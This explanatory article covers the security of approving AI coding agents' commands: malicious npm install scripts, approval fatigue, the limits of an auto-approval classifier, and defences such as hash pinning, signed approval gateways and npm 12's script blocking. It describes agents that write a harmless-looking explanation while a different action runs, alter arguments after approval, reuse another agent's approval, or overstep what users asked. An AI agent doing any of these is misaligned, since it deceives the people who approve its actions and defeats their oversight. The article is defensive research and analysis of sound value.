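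An attacker could have exploited this with a repository that had a malicious `postinstall` script in its own `package.json`, without stealing an account or compromising a popular package. If a user with automatic approval had opened that repository and the agent had decided to install its dependencies, the script would have run without a prompt. The published records give the flaw a high severity rating but list no victims.

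According to its release notes, Roo Code fixed the problem in version 3.26.0 by removing `npm install`, `npm test` and `tsc`, the TypeScript compiler, from its default list of auto-approved commands. The update also deleted these commands from existing users' lists, according to the project's security advisory, *Auto-approve allows npm install execution of malicious postinstall acripts* (mrubens, 2025). Otherwise, those users would have kept the unsafe setting.

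The fix made Roo Code ask for approval before an install, but users were still approving only the command's text. A later release of Roo Code's command-line version made automatic approval the default, so users who want prompts now have to request them.

### Who or what started the malicious code

None of these accounts documents an agent proposing and running a malicious install. A person ran the command at Trigger.dev, and an automated build did at Postman. Nx's maintainers documented installs by an editor extension, and their advisory mentions AI agents only in a list of other ways an install might start. Roo Code's advisory describes what an agent could have done.

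Two of the attacks did involve agents, but in other roles. The Nx script tried to use them as search tools once it was running, and the 2026 worms used the agents' start-up settings as a trigger.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about how often agents ran these installs. A command that an agent runs on a developer's machine uses the developer's account, so it may look like the developer's own command in the records. Trigger.dev knew who had run the install and roughly when, but still couldn't find the package.

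Who typed the command matters less for approval. Wherever the accounts describe an install command, it was a normal one that installed the package it named. An approval prompt for `npm install axios` at 1 a.m. on 31 March would have been identical to one from the day before.

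## What an approver can know from the text of a call

The prompts for the good and the malicious `npm install axios` were identical, so an approver who relied only on the prompt had to give both the same answer or choose at random. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof of this, then measure how much approval records leave out.

### Two runs behind one prompt

Let *I* stand for everything that can influence the approver's decision, including the command, its arguments, the user's request and the approver's general knowledge of such commands. Suppose two runs have the same *I*, but one is safe and the other is harmful. The right decision is to allow the first and block the second.

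Because *I* is the same in both runs, the approver allows each with the same probability, *p*. To be certain of being right, the approver needs *p* = 1 for the safe run and *p* = 0 for the harmful one. No value of *p* satisfies both, so the approver can't be certain of being right about both runs. This proof covers fixed rules, where *p* is always 0 or 1, as well as rules that involve chance.

An approver who allows such calls 97% of the time judges 97% of the safe runs correctly and 3% of the harmful ones. At 50%, the approver judges half of each correctly. Because there are only two possible decisions, the success rates for safe and harmful runs always add up to 100%, so deciding at random can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

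The best value of *p* depends on how common harm is and how much is lost with each kind of error. Let *h* be the share of these calls that are harmful, *B* the loss from blocking a safe call and *H* the loss from allowing a harmful one. The expected loss per call is (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)*B* + *hpH*. This is linear in *p*, so the best policy is either to allow every call or to block every call. Allowing every call is better when *hH* < (1 − *h*)*B*. In an invented example where one install in 10,000 is harmful and blocking a safe one wastes ten minutes, allowing every install is better unless a compromise wastes more than about 1,670 hours of work.

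Being more intelligent doesn't help an approver with such a pair, but having more information can. Looking up when the package's newest version came out, or reading its code, changes *I*, and the two runs may then look different. If no such information is available, Zhang and colleagues say the approver can assume the call may have all its possible effects, require another decision later, refuse the call, or contain its effects.

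The result may seem obvious, since nobody can tell apart two things that look the same, and the proof uses no facts about computers. Only measurement can show how often ordinary commands produce such pairs and how much extra information would separate them. If a command's text nearly always determined its effects, the result would hardly matter in practice. Wu and colleagues built such pairs on purpose, putting a harmless and a harmful tool behind the same command, and found that approvers who relied on text blocked both versions alike.

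### Everything one approval can set off

The same command can behave differently from one run to the next, so a cautious approver would want to know every run that an approval makes possible. Zhang and colleagues call this set of runs the execution closure and write it *C*<sub>Γ</sub>(*a*, *m*, *s*₀). Here *a* is the approved command, *m* is the set of project and package files that can select further code, *s*₀ is the machine's starting state, and Γ stands for the rules by which the tools expand the command.

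Each run in the closure begins when the permitted command starts. It ends when everything the command set off has finished or become idle, or when the run reaches another request that needs its own approval. The effects of the command and any processes it starts count, even if the command fails partway.

The closure of the chart install includes the runs in which the `postinstall` script downloads a program for macOS, downloads one for Linux, or fails to download one. It would also include any background process that kept working after the install had returned, as one did at Trigger.dev. It excludes the package's first import during a later `npm test`, because that is a separate request. Similarly, if an install plants a Git hook, writing the hook is part of the install's closure, but running it is part of the closure of the next `git commit`.

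An approval is closure-bound if its record covers the effects of every run in the closure: Eff(*τ*) ⊆ Rep(*p*) for all *τ* in *C*<sub>Γ</sub>, where *p* is now the completed approval record. One run with an unlisted effect is enough to prove that an approval fails this test, but no number of runs without one can prove that it passes, since the next run might have one. If an install script downloads and runs a file from a server where a stranger can replace it, the record would have to cover whatever any replacement file might do.

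A record that lists all six classes of effect for every command would easily pass the test because it would never have a gap, but the approver would learn nothing from it. Coverage is therefore useful only with a measure of how many listed effects actually occur.

### What the approval records left out

Zhang and colleagues tested whether approvals of single runs left out any of the effects. Their benchmark has 111 pairs, each an approval and the run that followed it. It covers nine mechanisms by which a command can start further code and uses the six classes of effect described earlier. For each pair, they captured what the approval listed before the command ran and collected evidence of the command's effects afterwards. They counted the pairs in which the approval had not listed at least one observed effect.

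They repeated the count with two more kinds of information. The first was general knowledge of the command, for example that a package install writes files. The second was project metadata, which a program extracted from files such as `package.json`, `build.rs` and `.mcp.json`. All of this information existed before the command ran, although they added it to the records afterwards.

| Mechanism | Pairs | Gaps in the record alone | With knowledge of the command | With project metadata too |
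|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm lifecycle scripts | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Python package builds | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cargo build scripts | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Docker builds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Git hooks | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor tasks | 13 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scripts that start other scripts | 13 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Code that tests import | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MCP servers | 14 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

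General knowledge closed 23 of the 40 gaps. It worked best for builds, which have predictable kinds of effect. For example, anyone who knows Cargo knows that `cargo build` writes files. It didn't help with MCP calls, because an approver can't tell from a tool's name whether a local program or a remote server will handle the call. Reading the project's files closed four more gaps.

The 40 out of 111 is not an estimate of how often approvals fall short in practice. Sixty of the pairs came from small test projects that the researchers built to exercise each mechanism, and half of these had gaps. Another 40 were controls, which ran shared test projects in five coding agents to check that differences in how the agents record approvals don't create gaps by themselves. None of the controls had a gap, but this depends on what counts as an effect. In 36 of them, the code read a planted value from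 its environment, which the rules don't count as one.

The other 11 runs used real public projects, including webpack, Vite, Flask and ripgrep, each at a fixed version. The number of runs with gaps fell from 10 to 2 with knowledge of the command, and to 0 with project metadata. The one run that never had a gap was an MCP configuration whose server never became available, so there was no activity for a record to omit. The researchers chose these projects because they contained mechanisms that start further code, so we would expect a high rate of gaps.

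Most of the real gaps were also unsurprising. In six of the ten, the record listed a process, but the run also wrote files. Two Docker builds wrote files and created a container, and two MCP calls used the network. Developers already expect an install to write files. A missing label is not a harm, so these ten runs mainly show that approval records omit even expected effects.

For security, it matters more that a complete set of labels doesn't make a call safe. Both the good and the malicious axios installs start processes, write files and use the network. An approver who knows what `npm install` generally does can predict all three classes, so a record with those labels would be complete in both cases, but the approver still couldn't tell the installs apart. To distinguish them, the record would have to name the particular files and servers, or identify the code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge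 that their classes leave out destination, intent, severity and credentials, and suggest that real systems add such details.

The counting is also lenient towards overprediction. For the Vite install, general knowledge of the command added file and network use to the prediction, but the run used only files. The benchmark counts that as a closed gap, though an approver would have seen a warning about a network connection that never happened.

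### Systems that trust the tool's description

Some authorization systems for agents check each call far more strictly than a prompt does, but they assume that the tool does what its description says. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language in which an application lists each tool's effects and sets limits on them. In the paper's running example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. A monitor checks where the text came from, whether the address is Alice's, and whether the agent has already tried to send it. The monitor's core functions have machine-checked proofs.

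Shivakumar and colleagues state that tools "must perform only declared effects" for their proofs to hold, and they list the behaviour of external tools among the system's assumptions. This is a reasonable assumption for a mail tool, because the application's developers choose the tool and can test it. For `npm install`, an accurate declaration would have to include anything the user's account can do. The monitor could then enforce its policy perfectly, but the only choice left would be whether to allow installs at all.

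ScopeGate similarly trusts the tools and assumes an attacker who "controls content, not code" (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*). Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular agent toolkits and found that none of them checks by default whether the specific values in a call are authorized, so a compromised model could redirect a payout to an attacker's account. ScopeGate compares those values with lists that the operator wrote in advance, and it blocked all 48 calls designed to evade it. But the people who published the malicious axios versions controlled code. A list of approved package names would have let those versions through because the name was correct.

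MCP makes the assumption harder to defend, because a harness can discover new tools from many developers while it runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that no central authority checks whether tools' names and descriptions fully state their effects. Yan had a model classify tools by consequence, such as sending or deleting, from their names, descriptions and input formats. The model agreed with human labels on the main action for 90 of 100 tools it had not seen before. The human labellers also worked only from the descriptions, so this result measures how well the model reads descriptions, not how well it predicts what the tools do when they run.

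### How people answer permission prompts

A prompt can reveal only so much, even to someone who reads every word, and most people don't read that closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have seen enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share of prompts that users approve at 97%, up from an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

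If harmful commands look the same as harmless ones, approving nearly everything may take the least effort. Users do reject requests when they have something to judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests.

Stronger evidence of fatigue comes from an experiment in which the danger was visible. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

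The testers had less to lose than they would on their own machines, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low from the start.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among the others. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who didn't, at 70% compared with 43%. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had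 used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, 31 of 290 reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects on files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

Android's history suggests that describing effects in prompts may not help people decide better. Before a user installed an app, Android's older permission screens listed what it could access, which is closer to a list of effects than a shell command is. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, report that a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues found that few users attended to these screens or understood them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, add that in later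 research on Android, people's willingness to grant access depended on the context. A list shown once, before the app has done anything, can't reflect that context.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests in office tasks, such as sending a file to an auditor. Some requests broke a restriction the user had set earlier. When shown a short description of the action, participants approved 55% of the harmful requests. The rate fell to 43% when the exact arguments were added, and to 33% when the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps were added too. When the same facts were presented as a single statement of the consequence, the rate was 24%, but the drop from 33% was too small to be statistically clear.

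With the short description, participants approved 92% of the safe requests and refused 45% of the harmful ones. Those rates add up to 137%, whereas they would have added up to about 100% if the safe and harmful requests had looked identical. With the statement of consequences, the total was 162%. The added information helped participants tell more of the requests apart, but it also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33.

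Yan tested a different approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. Some of them set one rule in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but their rate of blocking actions that went beyond the user's request was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they approved much of what they should have refused.

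### What auto mode reads

Auto mode avoids fatigue by having a second model, the classifier, decide. As Anthropic describes it, the classifier does not check tools that only read or search, or edits to files inside the project. It checks most other actions, including shell commands, unless one of the user's own rules already allows them. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every `python` command.

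The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions.

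This input is the *I* of the proof, and it determines which pairs the classifier can separate. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text is part of an earlier tool call. If the agent runs `make` in a project that someone else wrote, the input doesn't include the Makefile's text, even if the agent has just read the file. Removing tool results protects the classifier from manipulation but also removes information that could show what a command will do.

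Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went too far | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is the most realistic of the error rates but also the least precise, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly permit overwriting a project's history. The 17% therefore mostly reflects misjudged consent, and is weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss code whose danger never appears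 in the call.

Anthropic's August figures come from different tests and don't replace the 17%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, so it is far better than a tired person at catching danger that is visible in the text. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterward. Results outside Anthropic vary widely. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which miss rates were as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

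The improvement from 12% to 7% came mainly from giving the classifier more information about its surroundings. For a `git push`, its input now includes whether the destination is public, private or trusted. For a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved work, the input includes which changes the project contains. Two pushes with the same text can now get different decisions if their destinations differ.

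Anthropic lists no comparable addition for package installs. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode by default blocks commands that download code and run it directly, such as `curl | bash`. An `npm install` can do the same thing through a `postinstall` script, but the default exceptions to the block rules include installing packages that the project's manifest declares. The classifier can compare a package's name with the manifest, but it isn't given the code the registry will deliver under that name. The infected packages in Postman's build arrived as the project's own dependencies.

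## Tying an approval to exact code

The name `axios` referred to safe code on 30 March 2026 and, for about three hours the next morning, to malicious code. One remedy is to make an approval valid only for particular bytes, so that it no longer applies if the code changes. The approver then needs an exact way to identify the code, and the harness must run only what the approver saw.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance prove

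A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Some files must share a hash because there are far more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a download's hash matches the one recorded in the approval, the download is in practice identical to the approved file, bit for bit. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or what it does.

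A hash can also cover a list of other hashes. npm's lock file holds every package's hash, so an approval for `npm ci` that includes the lock file's own hash pins the contents of the whole install.

Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers the project's files and, through the hash of the previous commit, their history. Pinning a plug-in to a commit therefore fixes its code, whereas a branch name such as `main` refers to whatever commit is newest. Red Hat (2026) warns that people who reinstall a Claude Code plug-in without a pinned version get whatever is then on its default branch. Some plug-in marketplaces pin each plug-in to a reviewed commit, but a pin works only if the software checks it. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not verify that a plug-in's files matched its pinned commit.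 Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026).

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person could be a thief who stole the key.

Build provenance is a signed record that names the build service, source repository and automated workflow used to make a package. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of supply-chain security, places npm's provenance at its Build Level 2. This level requires a hosted build service that authenticates the record, so an uploader can't make an impostor package appear to come from the real repository. Level 3 also requires isolation, so builds can't affect one another or reach the signing key.

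### The same version range on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a project's `package.json` lists `example-charts` with the range `^2.4.0`. The team doesn't keep npm's lock file with the project. On Monday the newest matching release is 2.4.1. The agent asks to run `npm install`. The user has read the code of 2.4.1 and answers "yes, and don't ask again".

That night someone steals the publisher's token and releases a malicious version, 2.4.2. On Tuesday the agent runs `npm install` in a fresh copy of the project. Neither the command nor `package.json` has changed, so the stored rule allows the call without a prompt, and npm installs 2.4.2.

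If the team had kept Monday's lock file, it would contain version 2.4.1 and its hash. npm would have installed 2.4.1 again on Tuesday, because that version still fits the range, and it would have rejected a download whose contents didn't match the hash. If the lock file and `package.json` disagree, `npm ci` stops with an error, whereas `npm install` updates the lock file. The malicious release would reach the project only when someone updated the package, and the update would appear as a change to the lock file.

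Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, reports that on 28 August 2026 an attacker published eight malicious stable releases of this code generator in about 20 minutes. A project that accepted any 3.x release would have received the clean version 3.0.2 before the attack and a malicious one, 3.0.4, afterwards. The malicious releases ran the attacker's code during installation.

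If the team had first added `example-charts` on Tuesday, the lock file would have recorded 2.4.2, and every later install from that file would have fetched the malicious version. The agent may also be able to edit the lock file, so the harness has to compare the file's hash with the approved one just before the install. npm can also tie permission for a package's install scripts to an exact version, but someone still has to judge whether that version is safe.

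### Showing and running the same call

An approver also needs to be sure that the prompt describes the call that will run. Weng (2026) warns in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can describe a harmless action while a different one runs, because the agent writes the prompt's explanation.

Kodathala and colleagues, in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that prevents this. It is a separate program that the agent can't change, and it handles each call that needs approval as follows:

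1. The gateway converts the call into a fixed description. For example, it turns relative file paths into absolute ones and splits a shell command into separate arguments.
2. It writes the description in a standard format, so that equal descriptions always produce the same bytes, and computes their SHA-256 hash.
3. It builds an approval card from the description and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.
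4. If the user approves, the user's phone signs a message containing the hash and a number unique to this approval.
5. The gateway runs the description it stored, and only once. If the agent sends different arguments, nothing runs.

European payment rules similarly require that the authentication code a customer enters apply only to the amount and payee the customer saw. The gateway adds only a few milliseconds to a call, not counting the time the user spends deciding.

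Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that no action runs under an approval unless the user approved that exact description. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the user can register the phone, and that the approval page shows the same description that the phone signs. Tamarin found an attack whenever they removed one of these assumptions. When approvals weren't tied to a particular call, every simulated attempt by an agent to change the arguments after approval or use an approval twice succeeded. The gateway stopped all such attempts.

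Fifteen language models from nine vendors acted as approvers in a test of the card's effect. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, sometimes from the agent's description and sometimes from the card. They caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both addresses.

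The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real message contents. The models objected to the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with people. In simulations, an approver who believed the agent's explanation did no better with the card than with the agent's description, because the card still included the explanation. Removing the explanation box cut the success rate of those attacks from 54% to 5%. The 15 language models decided almost identically with and without the box, so they seem to have relied on the trusted fields.

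In all these attacks, the harm was visible in the call's arguments once trusted software displayed them. But a card for `npm install axios` would look the same for the good and the malicious release. The 98% is therefore strong evidence that approvers need an accurate description of the call, but weak evidence about installs.

Many agent toolkits don't reliably run the call that the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and could measure whether the approved call was the one that ran in eight approval mechanisms. Three mechanisms ran only the approved arguments. In one, anyone able to edit the stored session could substitute different arguments, and in the other four, another program or a later step could do so. The audit didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so it doesn't show how the most popular coding agents behave.

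### Failures that an approval token leaves

Wang's approval token covers the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted pattern and an expiry time. A program outside the model computes a hash of these details with a secret key. It repeats the computation for each later call and blocks the call if the hashes differ. Wang replayed recorded runs of Claude Code to find out which failures the token would have stopped.

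| Failure | Runs affected without the token | Runs affected with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| An approval from an earlier session still applied | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file that its text didn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A Git hook added an unintended edit to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

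The token let the test command and most of the commits through because none of their recorded details had changed. It stopped one commit, in which the agent had added another command to the approved text. The result for earlier sessions is less certain than it appears in the table because Wang simulated the earlier session with a made-up session identifier.

Adding a hash of the Git hook to the token would catch a hook that someone changed after the approval. In Wang's experiment, though, the hook was in place from the start, so its hash would have matched and the hook would still have added the edit. Someone would have had to read the hook before approving the commit.

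Wang also made an approved command name, `cat`, start a different program. `cat` normally just displays files, but this version also wrote to one in all 20 runs. In one run, after the approved command had already written to the file, the model declined to write to it, reasoning that it had permission only to read. Wang didn't test the token against this substitution. A token that included a hash of the program file could detect it, provided the approver had approved the genuine `cat`.

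### Stale consent

A call that is harmless when the user approves it can have a different effect by the time it runs. Suppose a user approves sending a sales report to the mailing list `sales-team`, which has five members. If someone adds an outside consultant to the list before the agent sends the report, the same call now sends it outside the company.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this "stale consent". Besides changed lists, it can arise when a database query matches new rows, when software fills in a default value, or when a name comes to refer to something else. The paper presents EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. EffectGuard works out what a risky action would do, without committing it, and asks the user to approve those specific effects. It checks again immediately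 before execution and allows the action only if the user approved every effect it would now commit. An action that would now do less than the user approved can still run.

The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 tool calls that language models proposed in four simulated settings. Approvals tied to a tool, a session or a call's arguments allowed an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of cases, and EffectGuard allowed none. Locking the approval to a snapshot of the state also prevented every unsafe effect, but unlike EffectGuard, it blocked some actions whose effects hadn't grown. Because the researchers built the settings to study changing state, the 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often stale consent occurs in ordinary use.

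Another option was to replace changeable names with specific values before asking for approval, such as replacing `sales-team` with its five addresses. This worked well in the 49% of cases where it was possible, but still let some unsafe effects through. Stale consent was much more common with tools that looked up a name at the last moment than with tools that received specific values. In the npm example, the version range is a changeable name and an entry in the lock file is a specific value.

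Other systems also check whether an approval is still current. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a user's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and one recorded state of the data behind the decision, and the agent can use it only once. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that when a lasting effect occurs, the evidence behind the permission must still be fresh and must concern that same effect.

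EffectGuard's method suits actions such as sending emails, issuing refunds and deleting database rows, where software can list the effects before committing them. An install script comes with no such list, so the harness would have to predict the script's effects or run it in isolation, and either could miss something the script does later.

### Malware with valid provenance

An exact identification of code can be correct and still not help, as happened with the code generator that Sharma investigated. The project's automated workflow published a package when someone posted a particular comment on a pull request, without checking who had posted it. An outsider opened two pull requests containing malicious code and posted the comment. The workflow installed that code and published it under the project's own identity, so the outsider didn't need a maintainer's password or stored npm token.

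Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* confirms that the malware shipped with valid npm provenance. The provenance correctly named the project's real release workflow, which had run the attacker's code. A user who checked the package's hash, signature and provenance would have found nothing wrong.

According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, the attackers in a May 2026 wave produced the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance, the TanStack packages. SLSA explains that a rule requiring the expected build service, repository and workflow would have accepted them because they came from the project's own automated builds. Some reports credited them with Level 3 provenance, but SLSA says the build service didn't meet that level's isolation requirements. A service that did would have stopped the attackers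 from planting code through a cache that several builds shared.

Isolation alone probably wouldn't have prevented every malicious release in August. Two of the ten malicious versions were pre-releases that the workflow, as instructed, built directly from the outsider's pull requests. Even a perfectly isolated build would have produced a malicious package from that code.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use "Tool Integrity" to mean that a tool or script does only what its documentation describes, and that the system enforces this at runtime. They compared six defences for general-purpose agents and found that none provided it, because all six assume that tools behave as described. Exact identification doesn't provide it either, because a hash only guarantees that every user gets the same package, even if that package contains a credential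 stealer.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that goes beyond identifying the call. It treats package manifests and install hooks as content that can cause effects, and requires separate permission for them. A validator decides which effects are acceptable, and the system ensures that the action matches that decision. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, no action escaped these checks, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. But the system guarantees only that the action matches the decision, so if the validator accepts a malicious install script, the script can still run.

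### Whether anyone read the pinned code

A pin is most useful when it points to code that someone has examined. After the August attack, Sharma advised users to return to known clean versions such as 3.0.2 and rebuild with a "reviewed lockfile". A reader can notice an unexpected package or version in a lock file, but the file contains names, addresses and hashes, not the packages' code. Reading the code of several hundred packages would take far longer than is worthwhile for most installs.

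Reviewing only what changed since the last approved version is more practical. In the August attack, one release grew from 41,621 bytes to 5,658,449, about 136 times the size, and the packages included large scripts that the attacker had deliberately made hard to read. StepSecurity, the company that published Sharma's analysis, reports that its automated scanner marked version 3.0.4 as a critical risk. These signs made the attack easy to spot once somebody looked, but a subtler change could pass both a quick reading and a scanner.

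SLSA also defines records of how a change entered a project's source code, including who made the change and whether it met the project's review requirements. A policy that requires these records could reject code from an unreviewed pull request even when the build provenance is valid. The policy would still depend on reviewers noticing problems in the code.

Users can share some of this work. SLSA describes independent rebuilders, who build a package again from the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, a difference between the two packages can reveal tampering during the original build. Rebuilding can't detect malicious instructions in the source, because both builds would include them. A trusted organisation can also check several kinds of evidence and publish one signed result, so users don't each have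 to repeat the checks.

Pinning also delays security fixes, because a project stays on its old version until someone approves a new one. A team that wants fixes quickly has to approve updates often, and each update can change hundreds of files. If the team accepts these changes without reading them, a malicious release gets into the lock file with the next update.

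## Stopping fetched code from running automatically

Pinning determines which code is fetched, but an install can still run that code immediately. A second remedy is to let a tool download a stranger's code but require separate permission to run it. Microsoft took this approach with Office documents in 2022, and security companies measured how attackers responded.

### The precedent of Office macros

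A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Before the change, someone who opened a spreadsheet from an email saw a warning with an "Enable content" button, and clicking it ran the author's macro. Criminals wrote documents that gave people reasons to click the button.

To treat strangers' files differently, Office needed to know where a file came from. When someone downloads a file or saves an attachment, Windows adds a label called the Mark of the Web, which records the file's origin as a number, such as 3 for the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives the order in which Office now checks a marked file:

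1. If the file is in a folder that the user or organisation has designated as trusted, its macros run.
2. If the macros carry the signature of a publisher that the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the organisation has set a policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this document's macros before the change, they still run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks them.

The new warning has a "Learn More" button instead of "Enable content". Users can still unblock the file, but they have to open its properties and tick a box.

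Microsoft began rolling out the change in a preview version in April 2022 and suspended it in early July. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* attributes the suspension to complaints from some customers, and adds that security experts then criticised Microsoft for giving in. The company rewrote its instructions for users and administrators, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and resumed the rollout on 27 July.

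Attackers had already begun moving away from macro-enabled attachments. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that their use of these attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files (archives and disk images that hold other files) rose by nearly 175%. Containers suited attackers because the mark stayed on the container and didn't carry over to the document inside.

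These figures end a month before the block reached most users, so they mainly show attackers reacting to Microsoft's announcements. Because they count campaigns, they also don't show whether attackers infected fewer people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by 2023 macros barely appeared in research data and attackers were trying other formats, including OneNote files with embedded scripts. IBM saw very little of the OneNote technique after March 2023, probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous embedded files in April.

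The new default made macros much less useful to attackers, who looked for other files that would still run code when opened. Unblocking a document gives its macros the same power as before, and the tick box doesn't describe what the macros do.

### What npm 12 no longer does by itself

npm made a similar change in July 2026, after the worms of the previous year had spread through install scripts. Besides the block on dependencies' scripts and implicit native builds, GitHub lists two further defaults in npm 12: npm no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories, or from web addresses outside the registry, unless the user allows it.

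The rule about Git prevents the attack that GitHub described in February, in which a dependency's settings file made npm run another program in place of Git. The `--ignore-scripts` option didn't stop this because it blocks only the scripts declared in packages, and npm runs Git to fetch a package.

Many developers don't have these defaults yet, because they use the version of npm that comes with Node.js. The npm team asked the Node.js release team to include npm 12 in Node.js 24 and 26, which it said most people use, but the dates were tentative. Node.js 24.20, which a WordPress contributor proposed adopting in October 2026, still came with npm 11.19. That version of npm offers the new controls but runs dependencies' scripts unless the user turns those scripts off.

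### Approving one package's script

Suppose the user installs `example-charts` with npm 12. The package three levels down, `example-render`, has a `postinstall` script that downloads a drawing program. npm unpacks `example-render`, skips its script, reports success, and then lists the packages whose scripts it skipped.

The user can now run `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, which lists each package that has an unreviewed script without changing anything. To allow the script, the user runs `npm approve-scripts example-render`. npm then adds an entry such as `"example-render@1.3.2": true` to the `allowScripts` field in the project's `package.json`. Once the team commits that file, the decision also applies on colleagues' machines and build servers.

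According to npm's manual, an approval normally covers only the installed version, so npm skips a new version's scripts until someone approves that version. Users can also approve a package by name alone, which allows the scripts of every future version. npm also uses the name alone, with a warning, if an old lock file doesn't record where the package came from.

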